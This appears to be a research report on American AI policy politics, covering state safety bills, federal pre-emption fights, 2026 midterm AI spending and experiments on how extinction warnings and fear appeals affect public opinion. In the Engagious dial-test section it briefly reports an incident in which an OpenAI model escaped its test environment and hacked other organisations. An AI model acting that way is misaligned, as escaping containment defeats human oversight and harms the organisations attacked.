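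Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not discuss what voters wanted in the message.

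Lobbying is an obvious alternative explanation. The American Prospect reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist with personal ties to Newsom, and that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had begun formal lobbying in California for the first time. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed the bill. The three of the eight in the most influential positions had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software firms in groups opposed to the bill, or from their employees.

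This evidence shows that the industry tried hard to change Newsom's mind, but not that it succeeded. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, and his objection to size thresholds was a serious argument that some people with no financial interest also made. It is much clearer that public opinion did not cause the veto, since more voters supported the bill than opposed it in every poll except the Chamber's. Newsom was in his last term and had little to fear from disappointed supporters. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

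### What California and New York gave up

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December under an agreement that similarly narrowed it.

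| Bill | Bans release of models posing an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for later violations |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as signed | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

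The most important loss was the bans in both original bills, which would have let the states sue a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous. The signed laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing and follow their own published plans. California's legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before the final vote. New York kept one stricter rule, which requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

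Public opinion probably did not determine the terms of these laws. The joint poll described SB 1047's audits and lawsuits by the attorney general, and 62% still supported the bill, so a governor following the polls had no reason to ask for less. By 2025, the people who could stop a bill in California had changed their position. Experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended disclosure rules, and Anthropic, a leading developer, endorsed SB 53 after stopping just short of endorsing SB 1047 in 2024.

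New York is a slightly better test of whether governors feared voters on this issue, because Hochul, unlike Newsom, was due to face re-election within a year. She still demanded a weaker bill. Either she judged that few New Yorkers would notice the difference, or she thought the industry's opposition would hurt her more than voters' disappointment. In both states, majority support for regulation made a law possible, but the governor and the companies had most of the influence over its content.

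### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies say fifty sets of rules would be unworkable. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed anything to replace them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill that passed by a single vote. Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

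Most voters polled agreed with the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of voters opposed it, including Republicans by 50% to 31%, and that 52% were less likely to support the whole budget bill because of it. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online and against the ban, so the poll's wording calls for some caution. The 52% figure is also doubtful because most people had never heard of the ban, so it is very unlikely to have changed how half of them felt about the bill.

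A 19-point margin among Republican voters also cannot explain why nearly every Republican senator voted the same way. The House, which answered to the same public, had passed the ban a few weeks earlier. Organised opposition had grown since then. Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had written to Congress to defend their states' laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. She negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, and then withdrew from the deal.

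The budget bill passed the Senate only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so its managers could not risk losing any supporter over AI. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban had no clear majority, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The 99–1 vote greatly overstates how many senators objected to pre-emption, because many were abandoning a provision that was going to fail anyway. State officials and child-safety groups, who had public support and cited it, probably did more to defeat the ban than voters did.

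Later events support this reading. Later in 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The president's party would probably not have tried again within six months if the 99 senators had been expressing a settled public verdict.

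In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to combine pre-emption with federal safety rules. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

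House Democrats, labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the bipartisan draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft therefore lost many of the people who might have campaigned for its mandatory audits, which most voters say they want.

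The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, published polls showing widespread opposition in both sponsors' districts. It interviewed voters in Obernolte's district on 14 and 15 May, about three weeks before the draft came out, so they can only have reacted to the group's description of it.

The most damaging disagreement over which rule to pass has been whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, but Congress has to decide whether state laws would stay in force. Companies have less reason to accept a federal law that leaves state laws in place, and supporters of strict rules have little reason to give up California's law for a federal one that might be weaker. Each side may prefer no federal law to the other side's version, even if both sincerely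 want national safety standards.

The dispute was still open in late November 2026. By then, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, had contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

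A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network supports candidates from both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's committees also set out to punish legislators who promote state rules. *AI super PACs flood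 money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes spending in state elections by committees on both sides.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted safety rules could support either man, and the pro-regulation side spent nearly twice as much as its opponents, so the result is weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation or that industry money works.

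After the primaries, the committees mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, while they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but another explanation is that committees of this type often give money to candidates who are certain to win, to earn goodwill and a good record.

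*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how easy races can inflate a political committee's win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee on which the AI networks modelled themselves, had a success rate of about 92%, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Win rates for AI committees need the same scrutiny. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted competitive races for the two industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve called by 4 November. Most of the two industries' money came from cryptocurrency firms, so the count is weak evidence about AI alone.

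Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most it spent on any competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races.

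The results give reason to doubt that AI policy decided many seats. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported because they wanted stronger safeguards. If voters had been choosing on AI regulation, the two networks' Republicans should have had different results. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, and a candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than who paid for the ads. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

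The money may have influenced policy even if it didn't change any election result. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide to avoid AI legislation, whatever caused Bores to lose. The midterms probably weakened this threat. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it launched with.

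### Voluntary review by executive order

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on government review of new AI models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the order let companies decide whether to have their models reviewed. This was much weaker than the mandatory standards most voters wanted. Garekar attributes this weakness to Trump's preference for light regulation and his belief that the United States must stay ahead of China.

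Trump took little political risk by going against the majority. In the July survey for Puck, 30% of likely voters approved of his handling of AI, 47% disapproved and 22% had no view. The gap between approval and disapproval was 17 points on AI and 26 points on the economy, where only 3% had no view. The economy was therefore a more urgent problem for him than the terms of a model review.

The administration did use compulsion in another case that month, when it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had no AI safety law to rely on, so it used export controls. There is no evidence that voters had asked for this either. The White House made both decisions without needing a vote in Congress, which also makes them easy to undo. Trump had revoked President Biden's order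 on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025.

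## Do warnings of human extinction change what people believe and want?

Most Americans already favour AI rules but few treat them as a priority, so a warning that only adds to the majority would change little in Congress. It would have to make people care more or act. Researchers have tested whether messages about AI change people's beliefs about the danger, their support for policies and their willingness to act. Reading about extinction makes people slightly more likely to believe in the danger, at least for a few minutes. The effect on support for rules tends to be smaller, and people find extinction less motivating than job losses, harm to children or damage to the environment.

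### Do extinction warnings distract from present-day harms?

Some critics think extinction warnings do damage when people believe them. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, among others, argue that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it in three survey experiments between February and June 2024, after registering their predictions so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

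Hoes and Gilardi recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons online and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risk. Another read five about present-day harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

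The existential risk headlines made people take that risk more seriously. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that result is much less certain.

The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present-day harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

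| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating of present-day harms | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
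| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of these seven changes are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold. It would have been evidence of distraction if it had replicated, but the rating rose slightly in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 for that rise implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

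Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present-day harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. A catastrophe for humanity should score far higher than biased software, so some people were probably answering a different question, such as how seriously they took each danger.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make ordinary people care less about present-day harms. They are weaker evidence about journalists and legislators, whom critics of the warnings also worry about. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited space and legislative committees have limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not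 "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### How far do beliefs move?

A single written argument seems to change people's beliefs very little. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or largely powerless, before and after showing each of them one argument. In the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%.

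An earlier round, in which each argument came with a list of counterarguments, had the opposite result, with 21 people lowering their estimates and only 7 raising them. The round was tiny, and the researchers call the whole project "small and scrappy". But nearly all public warnings draw some kind of reply, so an experiment in which people read only the warning will tend to exaggerate its effect.

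AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People's opinion of a message is therefore a poor guide to its effect on them.

An hour of discussion can move people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

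Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so 70% was not their forecast for a world that might regulate AI.

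Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

Much of this may not carry over to the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll that used the same sentence. There was no control group, so Kestin and Soares cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of spending an evening on the subject, or from politeness towards the speaker. Forty people who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to skip it, the results overstate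 the change.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or a harmful chatbot. Half of the stories followed one victim and half used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about a victim raised it more. The most compelling story, about a person poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one about an invented future event, so people can evidently respond to a harm that has not happened yet. Extinction is hard to write about in this way because it has no individual victim.

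Many warnings rely on the authority of the people giving them, but this worked poorly in both cases where researchers tried it. AI Impacts found that the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk. A reader of the survey offered a plausible explanation. The cited experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the average participant had started at 24%, so the experts may have sounded reassuring.

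The second case comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. In July 2026, Engagious played a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to pay attention to catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering.

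Engagious attributes the change to the incident. That may be right, but the firm had also changed other parts of the script, for example by adding a passage admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The groups were small and there was no control group, so the difference between July and August is worth testing in a controlled experiment.

### Do warnings raise support for rules?

Warnings about AI tend to change beliefs more than they change policy preferences. An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 is one example. In May 2024, the researchers divided about 3,000 Americans into three groups. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for work, health care, safety and education, another read an article on its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

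The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter as much. The article on benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and did not reduce support for regulation. The comparison is flawed because the researchers removed people who spent under 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The two article groups were therefore probably more attentive than the control group.

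Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found an even wider gap. They told some of their 2,142 American participants about the electricity AI uses. On scales from −100 to 100, this worsened people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, but raised their support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only about 5 points. The effects were almost the same whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

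In a third experiment, a warning about job losses made people more likely to want politicians to intervene, but only slightly increased their support for specific policies. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely than people who had read nothing to say that politicians should intervene. Their support for stronger regulation, redistribution or education rose only slightly, and by about as much as among people who had read an optimistic statement.

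None of these three experiments was about extinction, but an Oxford master's dissertation comes closer. Its author gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk, written in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the fearful one raised support for a six-month pause in development the most. The author calls the work highly imperfect and says she tested too many things at once, so the result needs repeating. But it suggests that writing about catastrophe can raise demand for rules, even when the writing isn't frightening.

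Beliefs probably move more than policy preferences for two reasons. Support for AI rules was already high, which leaves fewer people to persuade, and many people want rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In its July groups, Engagious found that participants backed all six policies it described, including government testing and an off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. If people support a testing rule for reasons other than worry about extinction, increasing that worry will not add much support.

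### Which warnings make people want to act?

Someone can believe a warning, support the rule it calls for and still do nothing. So in October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

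Their method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. That makes 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. A simple version of the score is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose, using invented counts, that respondents picked a message about jobs as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.20. A message about extinction picked as the most compelling 600 times and the least compelling 1,200 times would score about −0.17. This method has an advantage over ordinary ratings because respondents can't call every message excellent.

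Of the six message themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk came last or second-last in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people did not reject every message about mass death.

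This ranking cannot show whether any of the messages work. Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero, and a message can score above zero without motivating anyone or below zero despite motivating people. Researchers would need a control group that read nothing to find out whether an extinction warning makes people more willing to act, and this test had none. The test also relied on people's guesses about what would motivate them, which the music argument in AI Impacts' survey gives reason to doubt.

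Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored below zero largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made a user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. A better-written warning about extinction might likewise have scored higher, but extinction came last in a clear pattern across most groups, which is hard to explain by wording alone.

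The researchers were not neutral. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the paper argues at length, before presenting its test, that extinction messages fail. But they had no obvious wish for those messages to fail, since they share the goal of preventing catastrophe and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them too.

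A British trial with a stronger design reached a similar result. Social Change Lab ran it in March 2026. The group's funding page, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes its work on social movements in AI safety, climate and animal rights. According to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index is probably relative, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so 14 would not mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

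Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so the finding is fairly credible. The results differ more on what works best. Jobs came first in the American test, but Trippenbach and colleagues had not included an environmental theme in it. In the British test, jobs came well behind the environment. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also cast some doubt on the first place for jobs, because people cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

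A common explanation for why extinction warnings motivate people so little is that extinction seems far off, and the LessWrong post reports that British participants were readier to act on harms that were already arriving. But changing the predicted date alone seems to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and Zhang told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than people given the latest. Extinction differs from job losses in many ways besides timing, and saying it will come sooner may not make people any more motivated to act.

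### Do people follow through, and does the effect last?

Battiston and colleagues found that far more people said they would sign a petition about AI than signed one. They offered respondents a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% of respondents did. The drop was partly practical, because the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey.

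The pessimistic statement had done the most to make people want political intervention, but it had no significant effect on how many were willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is therefore too broad, since the reductions came from the statements that said things might turn out well. The researchers could not trace signatures on the website back to the statement each person had read, so these effects concern only intentions.

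More than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, according to the LessWrong post. This is far higher than 3% and shows how much the signing rate depends on how easy researchers make it to sign. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

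The effects of a single message also seem to fade quickly. Battiston and colleagues re-surveyed 2,991 participants about two months after their experiment and found no remaining difference in policy preferences between those who had read different statements. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and the German government had collapsed, which may have drawn attention away from the short statements about automation.

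Research on other subjects suggests that such fading is normal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people changed their attitudes by 12.9 percentage points after a conversation with an AI system that was trying to persuade them. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of that change remained. The effect of human persuaders, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. If the effect in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment faded at the same rate as the AI system's, a rise of 0.28 points would shrink to about 0.04.

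Outside these experiments, people may hear warnings many times, from different sources and over several years. Repetition might preserve an effect that one exposure cannot, though none of these experiments tested this. Search data give a rough idea of what happened outside the laboratory. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but even then they were rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero at that time and rose noticeably only in August 2025, when news outlets were widely covering the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

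## When do frightening warnings backfire?

A warning backfires, rather than simply failing because people ignore it, if it leaves them less convinced of the danger, less willing to act or more opposed to safety rules than if they had never heard it. A warning can also push a rival company or state to move faster, but that depends on governments and firms more than on public opinion. Each effect needs its own evidence, because the same warning can make people more worried but less willing to act.

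There is little evidence that frightening warnings make people disbelieve in a danger. There is better evidence that they can reduce the effort people put into addressing it, but it comes from research on climate change. Experiments on AI warnings have shown that they usually raise belief in the danger slightly and that extinction motivates people less than other harms do. Other common worries are that AI warnings cause despair, that false alarms reduce trust and that violent protesters discredit the cause. These are inferences from research on other subjects.

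### Do people believe the opposite of what they are told?

The idea that facts can strengthen a false belief became famous through an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler (2010). In autumn 2005 they gave 130 American students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war in words that could suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students read a version that also reported that an official inquiry had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read this correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among everyone else, the correction reduced agreement from 22% to 13%.

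The experiment included only 33 conservatives. If those who read the correction had agreed at the same rate as those who did not, about four fewer people would have agreed. The experiment also included a small test of fear, in which some of the students wrote about their own death before reading the article. This had no significant effect on their beliefs about the weapons or on their response to the correction.

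Later research mostly failed to find the effect. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, pointed out that only two of the five original experiments he ran with Reifler had produced it. Other researchers then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 participants. They chose polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely, but no correction backfired. Nyhan now calls such effects "extremely rare in practice".

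He thinks false beliefs instead survive because corrections that work at first often lose their effect while politicians and media on a person's own side keep repeating the false claim. For example, more Americans accepted that Barack Obama had been born in the United States after he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level.

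Unlike a correction, a warning about AI usually adds a worry without contradicting something people already believe. Most Americans also have no party position on AI to defend. Both differences make this kind of backfire less likely. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines raised belief in the risk. The only contrary result came from a very small AI Impacts round that included counterarguments, and the counterarguments may simply have persuaded people. If Nyhan is right about why false beliefs last, the bigger danger is that party leaders will start telling their supporters to dismiss AI warnings.

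### Does fear make people look away?

Psychologists call a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice a fear appeal. According to a long-standing theory, frightened people act to reduce the danger if they believe that the recommended action would work and that they could carry it out. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or disparaging whoever raised it. The theory seems to fit AI well, because extinction is about as frightening as a threat can be and one person can do little about it.

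Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. They measured the effect of each message as a standardised difference:

d = (average in the group shown more frightening content − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A positive d means that people moved towards the advice, and the average d was 0.29. If scores are normally distributed, a typical person in the more frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

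Fear appeals worked better when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. The average effect was 0.43 with that assurance and 0.21 without it. Leaving it out therefore weakened a fear appeal but did not make it backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested many other conditions in which theorists had expected fear appeals to backfire, including messages that mentioned death, and found none in which they did.

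In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though the margin of error was wide, from −0.34 to 0.24. If the same holds for AI, a campaigner who describes a severe accident may persuade as many people as one who describes extinction.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were more pessimistic in *Threatening communication*. They accepted only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy independently and then measured what people did. In these, a threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think they could respond effectively (d = 0.31). This design is better than comparing messages from different studies, which may differ in many ways besides the remedy. But only six experiments qualified, so the estimate is much less certain than the strict design suggests.

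Both reviews found that offering a remedy helps, but they differ on whether fear without one helps a little or not at all. A later meta-analysis found no added effect from telling people that they were capable of the recommended action, so people may care more about whether the action would work. That would be a problem for AI campaigns, because almost anyone can sign a petition, but it protects the signer only if legislators respond and the resulting law works.

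Health research may also be a poor guide to AI, because someone who gets vaccinated protects themselves whatever other people do. In the larger review, 202 samples came from messages about health and only 13 from messages about the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.45.

Messages that described a severe outcome and also stressed the listener's own risk clearly changed behaviour. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Extinction is as severe as an outcome can be, but many people think it is unlikely to happen to them, which might help explain why extinction did so badly in the tests of willingness to act on AI.

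### What have climate campaigns learned about doom?

Climate campaigners have argued about frightening messages for much longer than AI campaigners have. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) is probably the best-known evidence that such messages can reduce belief in climate change. Many people assume that the world is fair and orderly, and that people generally get what they deserve. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a catastrophe that harms innocent people threatens this assumption, and that some people keep the assumption by denying the catastrophe.

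The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, 97 students read an article that began with facts about global warming and ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

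In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences before watching a video of children in danger from climate change. Half got sentences about justice prevailing. Afterwards, this group was more sceptical about climate change than the other volunteers and less willing to change how they lived.

The samples were very small, and neither experiment isolates the effect of fear. In the first, the two articles differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a solution. In the second, everyone watched the same video, so the comparison shows the effect of the sentences but not whether the video itself reduced belief. Willer and Feinberg later accepted the criticism about sample size. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original experiments underpowered, meaning too small to be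 reliable, and proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 participants.

Positive findings about fear appeals also don't always replicate. In one experiment, a threatening climate message led young adults to see more risk and be more willing to engage in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample and found neither effect, which means the message failed to persuade, not that it backfired.

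Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tried 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented frightening information about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort.

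*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a related analysis of 60 countries, explains how the last of these was measured. Participants could choose to search screens of numbers for particular combinations, a dull task that earned them nothing but led to the planting of real trees. People in the control group had read a passage from a literary text. The task is valuable because it took time and concentration, unlike agreeing with a statement.

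The frightening message increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But it also reduced tree planting, and it reduced support for climate policies among people sceptical about climate change. The best intervention for belief, which made climate change feel closer to people's own lives, raised it by only 2.3%. A campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them would have chosen the frightening one and missed these harms.

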